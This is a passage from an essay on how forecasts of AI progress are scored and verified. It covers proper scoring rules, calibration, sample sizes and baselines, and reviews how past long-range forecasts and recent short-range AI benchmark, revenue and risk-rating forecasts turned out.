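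Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. It differs most from the Brier score when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 99.9% instead of 99% raises the Brier score only from 0.98 to just under 1, but raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes, because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss such events.

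### Scoring a date or a number

A forecast of a date is a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each year, and a judge can add up their Brier scores. The imaginary forecaster gave a 50% chance that an AI would pass the eight-hour threshold by the end of 2028. Suppose an AI first passes it during that year.

| By the end of | Her probability | Has an AI passed? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
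| 2027 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 2028 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 2029 | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| 2030 | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |

The total, 0.53, is her *ranked probability score*. If she had flatly predicted 2030, with no spread at all, she would have scored 2, the number of years by which she was wrong. For a number such as next December's best time horizon, the judge uses possible values instead of years and makes the steps between them ever smaller. The sum then becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score:

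CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

where *F*(*z*) is the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of *z* or less, *y* is the actual result, and the bracket equals 1 when *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise.

The judge has to set a final year for date forecasts in advance. Otherwise, a forecaster who leaves some probability for "never" would have a small error added to their score every year forever. The judge also has to decide in advance how to measure errors, and for a quantity that grows exponentially, scoring the logarithm is better. A forecast of 3.4 hours is off by one doubling whether the result is 1.7 hours or 6.8, but measured in hours, the second error is twice as large.

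### Calibration and discrimination

A good forecaster needs both *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and *discrimination*, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose six of 20 questions turn out "yes". Ann answers 30% to all 20. Ben answers 50% to ten questions, five of which turn out "yes", and 10% to the other ten, one of which does. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben shows discrimination. Cara sorts the questions as Ben does, but she is poorly calibrated because she says 90% where he says 50%, and 50% where he says 10%.

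The average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

| | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Cara | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is "yes", so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Cara has insight but scores far worse than Ann, who has none. A reader who knew about Cara's habit could correct for it and get forecasts as good as Ben's, but would first need to see much of her record.

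The case that such records are easier to build from short-range forecasts rests on four claims:

1. The answer arrives while people are still relying on the forecaster or the method.
2. The test still exists by then, and its terms still mean the same thing.
3. There are enough questions to separate skill from luck.
4. There is a simple baseline to compare the forecaster with.

All four concern the grading. A question can pass on every count and still be very hard to answer.

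### An answer in time to use it

Someone deciding in 2027 whose AI forecasts to trust can look up how the same people did in 2025 and 2026. The results of a 25-year forecast arrive too late to help in this way. Tetlock put long-range questions to political experts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year outcomes weren't known until 2022. The delay also weakens the incentive to be careful. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the best-known long-range forecasting studies for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* As far as he could tell, nobody connected with those studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

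Waiting provides some evidence before a forecast's due date, but very little. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance each year, another gives it 10%, and three years pass without it. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.98³, or 94%, and the second gave it 0.90³, or 73%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.3 to 1. After ten years without the event the ratio is 2.3 to 1, and it takes about 35 years to reach 20 to 1. If the event instead happened in the first year, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by 5 to 1. A forecast that human-level AI is a long way off can therefore be refuted quickly, but confirming it takes decades.

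Short-range AI forecasts have a milder version of this problem, because their methods go out of date. METR introduced its second task suite ten months after the first and had extended the tasks again by November 2026. A two-year forecast made in March 2025 can be checked in March 2027, but by then few people will still use the version of the method that produced it.

Developers of AI forecasting systems can also test their methods without waiting. The Hindustan Times reports that they can give a model only the information available before some past date, ask it about events that have happened since, and repeat this as often as they like. In principle this would work for ten-year forecasts too. But the model's training data may already contain the answers, and a developer who keeps adjusting a system against the same questions may improve it only on those questions.

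### A test that still exists

Wording and saturation can make a forecast hard to check at any range, but a longer range leaves more time for these problems to arise. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. The forecasters could hardly have been clearer about something that did not exist yet, and people who now write about AI in 2050 face the same difficulty.

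Even a clear forecast can be hard to check decades later, because the data source it relied on may no longer exist. In 1967, a forecaster predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers who later tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 or over.

Many long-range forecasts are precise, which is a fair objection to treating range as the problem. Muehlhauser lists several, including one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, so anyone can see that the forecast was wrong. A forecast from 1980 put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. People had defined and measured both quantities long before the forecasts and had strong reasons to keep measuring them. AI has few quantities like that. Spending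 on computer chips may be one, but no AI benchmark has yet stayed useful for 28 years, the span of the carbon dioxide forecast.

Even short-range forecasts sometimes can't be checked. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about current affairs, all due within about three months. An expert who checked 100 of them had to annul three. In two cases, the source named in the question did not publish the necessary data, and in the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues put the annulment rate at about 4%, compared with about 8% for questions that people write for Metaculus.

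Two of the three faults were there from the start, and a longer wait would not have made them worse. Only a shutdown becomes more likely as the wait gets longer. One case is far too few to estimate a rate from, but if one question in a hundred lost its source every three months, a third would lose theirs within ten years.

Forecasters can protect a question against this by naming people, instead of a source, to judge the outcome. Metaculus once asked whether certain companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would settle any disagreement. Muehlhauser points out that anyone answering such a question is also forecasting the judges' psychology, and has to allow for the chance that the judges won't or can't give a verdict. That chance is small over two years but larger over 25,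 when some of the judges may have died.

### Enough questions to tell skill from luck

A forecaster who says 70% is not wrong if the event fails to happen. Only a collection of such forecasts can show whether her 70% means 70%. Suppose that the events she calls 70% likely really happen 60% of the time. The number of independent questions needed to show this is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 170

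The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly flagging a well-calibrated forecaster to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a badly calibrated one. Ten questions are far too few to distinguish them. On average, six of the badly calibrated forecaster's ten events would happen, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer 35% of the time.

Someone who makes four short-range forecasts of 70% a month has 170 of them in three and a half years. She could also make 170 ten-year forecasts in an afternoon, and at first sight those would do just as well once they came due. The trouble is that they would all depend on the same decade. If *n* outcomes are correlated, with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, they carry only as much information as

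*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Forty questions with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 40 / 8.8, or about 4.5. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the value can never rise above 1/*ρ*, which is five. What helps is more separate periods. Twenty years have room for two ten-year periods but 20 one-year periods.

Bosse and colleagues reduced the correlation by spreading their questions over court cases, hurricanes, financial markets, space launches and diplomacy. Someone who forecasts AI can't do the same, because the general pace of AI progress affects nearly every question. If a company finds a better way to train models, scores on mathematics, programming and hacking tests may all rise within months, and a forecaster who expected slow progress will be wrong about all of them. Nobody knows the true correlation between such questions, and 0.2 is only an illustration.

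This severely limits the evidence that short-range forecasts can provide. On these figures, a forecaster who answers 40 AI questions a year would need almost 38 years to show that her 70% forecasts should have been 60%. At 40 new questions a month, she would need a little over three years, provided each month's surprises were unrelated to those of the month before. A single good year in AI forecasting contests, with dozens of questions right, may reflect little more than one correct guess that progress would be fast.

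Gross errors are much easier to detect. If events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen only half the time, ten independent questions give a better than 80% chance of detecting her overconfidence. With the correlation of 0.2, it takes three annual rounds of 40 questions to get that much evidence. A few years of short-range results can therefore identify people forecasting AI who are wildly overconfident, but can't rank the competent ones.

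### A baseline for comparison

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that world population will still be above five billion in ten years. A forecaster could also be perfectly calibrated by giving coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. To show skill, a forecaster has to beat a *baseline*, a simple mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

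Scores on different sets of questions can't replace that comparison. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.134 on the questions of Bosse and colleagues, where lower is better. That is far better than the 0.21 it would have scored by always forecasting 29%, which is about the share of those questions whose answer was "yes". On Tetlock's 25-year questions about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a person who answered 0% every time would have scored 0.12, which is better than Gemini's score but took no skill, because few of the countries acquired them.

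Baselines are easy to find for short-range AI forecasts. For next year's score on a benchmark, the baseline can be this year's score or a line through the past few scores. Long-range forecasts usually lack baselines. Muehlhauser found that most old forecasting exercises had not recorded any, and an event that has never happened has no past frequency to use as one.

Still, someone has to choose the baseline, even at short range. METR's fastest and slowest fits are both reasonable estimates of the trend, but the dates they give for reaching a time horizon of one working month are 13 months apart, so a forecaster could beat one and lose to the other. A contest organiser can avoid a dispute over which baseline to use by publishing it before the forecasts come in. The organiser could do the same for a 20-year forecast, but the candidate trends would be so far apart by then that beating one of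 them may mean very little.

### What old long-range forecasts teach

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and concluded that we can learn little from past ones. The problems included vague wording, missing data, weak incentives and a lack of baselines. Long-range forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since having half your predictions come true is excellent if you claimed 50% confidence but terrible if you claimed 90%. Very few studies could show with any confidence why some forecasts did better than others, which is hard without randomly assigning forecasting methods or some other strong way to isolate causes. It was also unclear how much the evidence applied to the forecasts his own organisation makes.

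Muehlhauser also paid for a new study of old forecasts, which had similar problems. The researchers read every forecast as a claim that something would *first* happen around a certain year, which makes little sense for many of them. He advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead, and the old predictions that had already failed looked much like the new ones. They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

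Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' dates were no different from those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace noticed that the public data had no column for expertise (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on an expert's authority instead of a model or argument. Ray Kurzweil and four other well-known forecasters were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Both researchers accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

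| Who predicted | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the numbers in each are small. Every group except "others" still favors dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This preference isn't necessarily irrational. A person who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always give a median date 20 years away, however long she has been waiting. But this would imply that she had learned nothing from decades of research about whether AI was getting closer.

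The collected predictions are a poor sample of opinion. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that public statements give dates up to a decade too early because bold predictions are more likely to be published, and that optimists are more likely to enter the field, which shifts the median by about another two decades. The predictions also differ by about a century, so many of them must be badly wrong, although the set as a whole could still be informative.

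### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of these faults. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 to estimate the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare nuclear weapons and test one within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 round added 40 questions about borders and breakaway regions. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The table gives their average Brier scores. "Known frequency" is a baseline that always forecasts the actual share of "yes" answers, which nobody could have known in advance.

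| Topic and range | No change | Known frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

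At 25 years, both groups beat both baselines on both topics, which some sceptics had thought impossible. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), their reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because a country can only build a bomb if it meets well-understood technical and political conditions, while borders change for many local reasons.

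The specialists gave average 25-year chances of 75% to India, 72% to North Korea and 71% to Pakistan, the only three that went on to test nuclear weapons and declare that they had them. Iran got 52%, Iraq 37%, and no other named country more than 6%. Three countries picked at random from the 23 candidates would be the right ones one time in 1,771. But anyone who read a good newspaper could probably have narrowed the list to those five, and three picked at random from five would be right one time in ten.

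Tetlock and colleagues report a probability of less than one in a thousand that chance produced the specialists' lead over the generalists. That calculation treats 126 combinations of country, year and range as separate pieces of evidence, although they are far from independent. Pakistan alone supplies six of them, and its tests followed India's in the same year. The evidence for the lead comes from only a few countries in one period of history. However, the lead remained when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and again as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed.

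To give long-range forecasters a fair chance, the study included only topics on which between 5% and 25% of the cases would change over 25 years. AI abilities have changed much faster than that, so the study is better evidence that long-range forecasting skill is possible on some topics than that anyone has it for AI.

### How accuracy falls with range

In the table above, errors on both topics grow with range, but by very different amounts. One useful measure is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance to an event that happened than to one that didn't, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. On nuclear questions, this probability fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 years for the specialists, and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the generalists. On border questions, it fell from 0.86 to about 0.75 for both groups.

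Over shorter ranges, accuracy depends as much on who is forecasting as on how far ahead they look. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock helped to run for a US intelligence research agency, mostly asked about events one to six months away. According to Muehlhauser, its ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a little over a year before a question closed. Its superforecasters did much better than chance at that range, and about as well as they did four months before closing. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead matched ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Results for the longest ranges come only from questions that stayed open for over a year, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

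Tetlock's earlier work led to the common claim that expert predictions are close to chance after five years. Muehlhauser rechecked the published numbers, which compare forecasts one or two years ahead with longer-range forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. The longer-range forecasts were closer to chance, but the drop in accuracy was smaller than the claim had led him to expect.

An AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, but that contest covers only four months. Nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasters over years, because good ones haven't existed long enough.

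Some things are easier to foresee at long range. Poast notes in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that it is easy to predict that the continents will one day rejoin. Daniel Treisman found that economic development is a better guide to whether a country becomes democratic over the long run than over the next few years. Similarly, someone could be right that AI will eventually do most office work without knowing whether it will happen this decade or next. Her forecast for 2100 might be easier to get right than her forecast for 2030, but only the 2030 forecast can be checked soon.

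### Whether the checkable questions matter

A government may want to know whether AI will put millions of people out of work or help someone build a weapon, rather than whether a model will score 90% on some benchmark by December. Much of what it wants to know is further off and hard to measure, so forecasters who want a good record have a strong incentive to predict benchmark scores instead. They may then become experts on how one company runs its tests, which is of little use to anyone planning for 2040.

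This is a serious objection to treating a short-range record as the goal, but it doesn't make long-range questions more informative. The objection also overstates how closely a question's importance is tied to its range. For example, how often OpenAI's agents complete a day's research without help is a short-range question with large consequences. When AI will meet Metaculus' definition of "weakly general" is a long-range question, but the date may depend on how well an AI plays an old video game.

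More fundamentally, Poast thinks that scoring yes-or-no events misses what a good theory provides, which is a prediction of the form "yes if this, no if that". Tetlock and colleagues largely agree. They say a policymaker would learn much more from knowing how sanctions or threats would change the chance of Iran declaring itself a nuclear power than from knowing the chance alone.

Poast's main example is a 1990 prediction by the political scientist John Mearsheimer that Europe would return to the wars of its past. The prediction assumed that NATO would dissolve. NATO grew instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". That is too generous, because the condition was never met and nobody can say whether Mearsheimer was right. Conditional forecasts about AI can have the same problem. A claim about what AI will do by 2045 if governments leave it alone is likely to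 go untested, since governments have 19 years in which to interfere, but the same claim about next year will probably be tested.

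## How short-range forecasts of AI have turned out

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast AI results, mostly one to three years ahead, and then published what happened. AI systems usually scored higher on tests than forecasters expected. Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory, such as revenue and public concern, were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The table lists the main forecasts whose dates have passed, plus three for the end of 2026 that AI has already exceeded. For the 2022 tournament, the percentages are the chances that superforecasters and experts gave to the result that occurred.

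| Exercise | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| | Something Something v2 score, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| | Adversarial CIFAR-10 score, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | MATH score, 2024 | 9.3% and 21.4% chance | Occurred |
| | MMLU score, 2024 | 7.2% and 25% chance | Occurred |
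| | QuALITY score, 2024 | 20.1% and 43.5% chance | Occurred |
| | Mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Occurred |
| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 | RE-Bench score, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| | SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| | Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| | OSWorld score, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
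| | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| | Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Expert panel, 2025–26 | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | under 32% for most | 94% by September 2026 |
| | LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | under 23% on average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours | passed by May 2026 |

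### Four years of progress in ten months

The oldest exercise in the table produced one of the largest misses. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. According to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would have achieved on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in videos and whether it can still classify images altered to fool it.

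Each forecaster gave a probability distribution over possible scores, and Hypermind combined these into one forecast. Two of the four results fell outside its 90% intervals. If the four benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss at least two about 5% of the time. On MATH, the crowd expected the best score to rise from 6.9% in 2021 to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The best score reached 50.3% in June 2022, so AI made nearly four years of expected progress in the first ten months. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

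The contest's prize money was low, at about $20 per person for each forecast, and Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which made some intervals too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, whose software had no such limit. 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

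The size of the miss was also partly due to luck. Google's researchers published the 50.3%, achieved by a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If they had published a day later, the MATH record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high, even though AI was just as capable. The MMLU score would still have beaten its forecast. The accuracy of a forecast of a record on a fixed date depends heavily on when companies publish, so a single year's result can mislead in either direction.

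Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the June 2023 scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. Both were close to the middle of his forecasts. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low, even though they had another month of information.

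He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Before the result, he had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and thought they might add 14 points in total; the gain was about 18. He estimated that eight points came from training a model on its own worked solutions, and most of the rest from a bigger and better-trained model. He had foreseen most of these sources but had forgotten that the next model would also learn from more data. This kind of check is rare because it requires forecasters to publish their reasoning as well as their numbers.

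Sarma and colleagues repeat Steinhardt's finding that he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Steinhardt acknowledges that the finding rests on two questions, and he was ranking himself. He placed the experts and superforecasters from the 2022 tournament below himself, but their forecasts were for 2024, so he had to judge them against what Metaculus expected in 2023.

### Superforecasters and experts

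The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has since produced results. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main steps. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued again before revising their forecasts.

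By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI on all four of the tests in the table, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters underestimated it more, giving the four results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

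The strength of this evidence depends on whether the four results are independent. Dividing the probability the experts gave each result by the probability the superforecasters gave it produces ratios between 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four came from the rapid improvement of language models. If they amount to a single observation, the evidence is weak, nearer 3 to 1.

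The results on climate technology give another reason for caution about the experts' lead. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

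Some superforecasters may also have missed recent news. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%. They later raised their forecasts. The experts may have done better at first partly because they had already heard about Minerva.

### What the median can fix

The participants did much better as a group than as individuals. When the Forecasting Research Institute took the median forecast on each question, accuracy improved by roughly one standard deviation of the participants' individual accuracy. The most and least accurate types of participant differed by less than a fifth of that amount.

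Taking the median of several forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score at 40%, 60%, 66%, 85% and 95%, and the score turns out to be 70%. Their average error is about 17 points, but the median, 66%, is off by four. The median is also less sensitive than the mean to a single extreme answer. Changing the 40% forecast to 5% would lower the mean by seven points and leave the median unchanged.

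If everyone errs in the same direction, however, their errors don't cancel out. Had the score in the example been 97%, the forecasters' average error would have been 28 points, and the median forecast would have been off by 31. This is roughly what happened with AI in the tournament. Pooling made the forecasts more accurate across 38 questions on several subjects, but it could not correct a shared belief that AI would progress slowly.

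Individual participants, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two simple baselines across the 38 questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change baseline, but they didn't beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple baselines do well on both. The result is little guide to forecasts of AI in particular, because a forecast of no change would have done badly on AI test scores.

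### A crowd that got most scores right

The best results for human forecasters come from a survey that the website AI Digest opened in December 2024, in which 421 people answered questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior people who work on AI or study it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is far earlier than most researchers expect. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

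The median forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and for FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks. The best score when the survey opened was 2%, but about a week later OpenAI announced 24% for its new model o3, and the organisers eventually updated the figures they showed respondents. Anyone who answered after that had to predict a rise of 17 points instead of 39.

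The outcomes are uncertain too. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 is for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better. The organisers first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction raised the forecasters' error from six points to nearly 13, after people had started drawing conclusions from the survey.

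Respondents were furthest off on Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions. Their median forecast was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. The gap is only eight problems, because Anthropic had tested its model on 39. Few respondents explained their answers, but those who did tended to cite the difficulty of the problems rather than extend the trend in earlier scores. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

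The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the score reached only 81%. Respondents had reasoned that companies were training their models to do well on the benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly from around 70% to 90%. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled by the result. It doubted that faulty problems were responsible, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But based on OpenAI's later audit, faulty tests could have limited an honest solver to about 84%, so respondents may have misjudged the benchmark more than they misjudged AI.

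### An expert panel that fell behind within months

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began forecasting in 2025, with much more evidence of rapid progress, but its forecasts for the same mathematics test, FrontierMath, were less accurate. Todd, who joined in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

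Part of that rise might come from a change in the test. The 40% is for the original FrontierMath without Tier 4, while the 94% is probably for the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. Even if the original version would have rejected every answer to the 42% of problems that had errors, a model scoring 94% on the corrected version would have scored about 55% on the original, still far above 32%.

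LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, shows a similar gap. Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, and AI reached 53% a year before the deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel was asked about the benchmark's hard problems. Todd doesn't specify whether the 53% is for those problems, and if it included easier ones, the forecasts were closer than they appear. The panel's views also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

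Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to be about three hours at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos preview passed three hours in the spring, on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and thought in October that the forecast was on track.

The medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and about half to disagreement between experts. Some panel members may therefore be right even when the median turns out badly wrong, and the institute plans to identify those members and ask what else they believe.

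### Revenue, public concern and dangerous abilities

The respondents who forecast test scores so well underestimated revenue by almost half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

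If respondents multiplied the starting figure by the growth they expected, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Growth of 3.4-fold from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure thus accounts for about half of the miss, measured in doublings, and expecting too little growth accounts for the other half. Many respondents had written that they were extending past growth of two or three times a year.

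Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but only about 0.6% did. Some had predicted more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would make AI a leading political issue within the year.

The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much from.

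Respondents misjudged the weapons rating partly because of how OpenAI defined it. A model would be rated "high" if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the models couldn't do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the second was enough for a "high" rating, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done it.

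According to Epoch AI, superforecasters and biology experts in a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study also drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with dangerous biology. Participants expected AI to take years to reach one threshold that a model had reportedly already met. This error is worse than forecasting too low a benchmark score, because the participants were wrong about the present. It is also easier to avoid, because someone could have run the test before asking for forecasts.

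The expert panel's forecasts of AI use were also mostly too low. Members typically expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right.

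Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers a larger set of 111 questions, which Open Philanthropy commissioned and which looked from six months to over six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. On these, Metaculus users showed no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. They underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the stock-market value of technology companies.

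Prieto points out that some of those measures had little to do with AI progress. One concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, when AI brought in very little revenue. Since then, forecasters have gone from perhaps overestimating AI's economic effects to underestimating its revenue. Their forecasts of test scores show much less sign of such a change.

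### Two forecasters who graded themselves

Cotra finished third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Contrary to the usual pattern, she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, as she reported in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Like the other respondents, she greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion.

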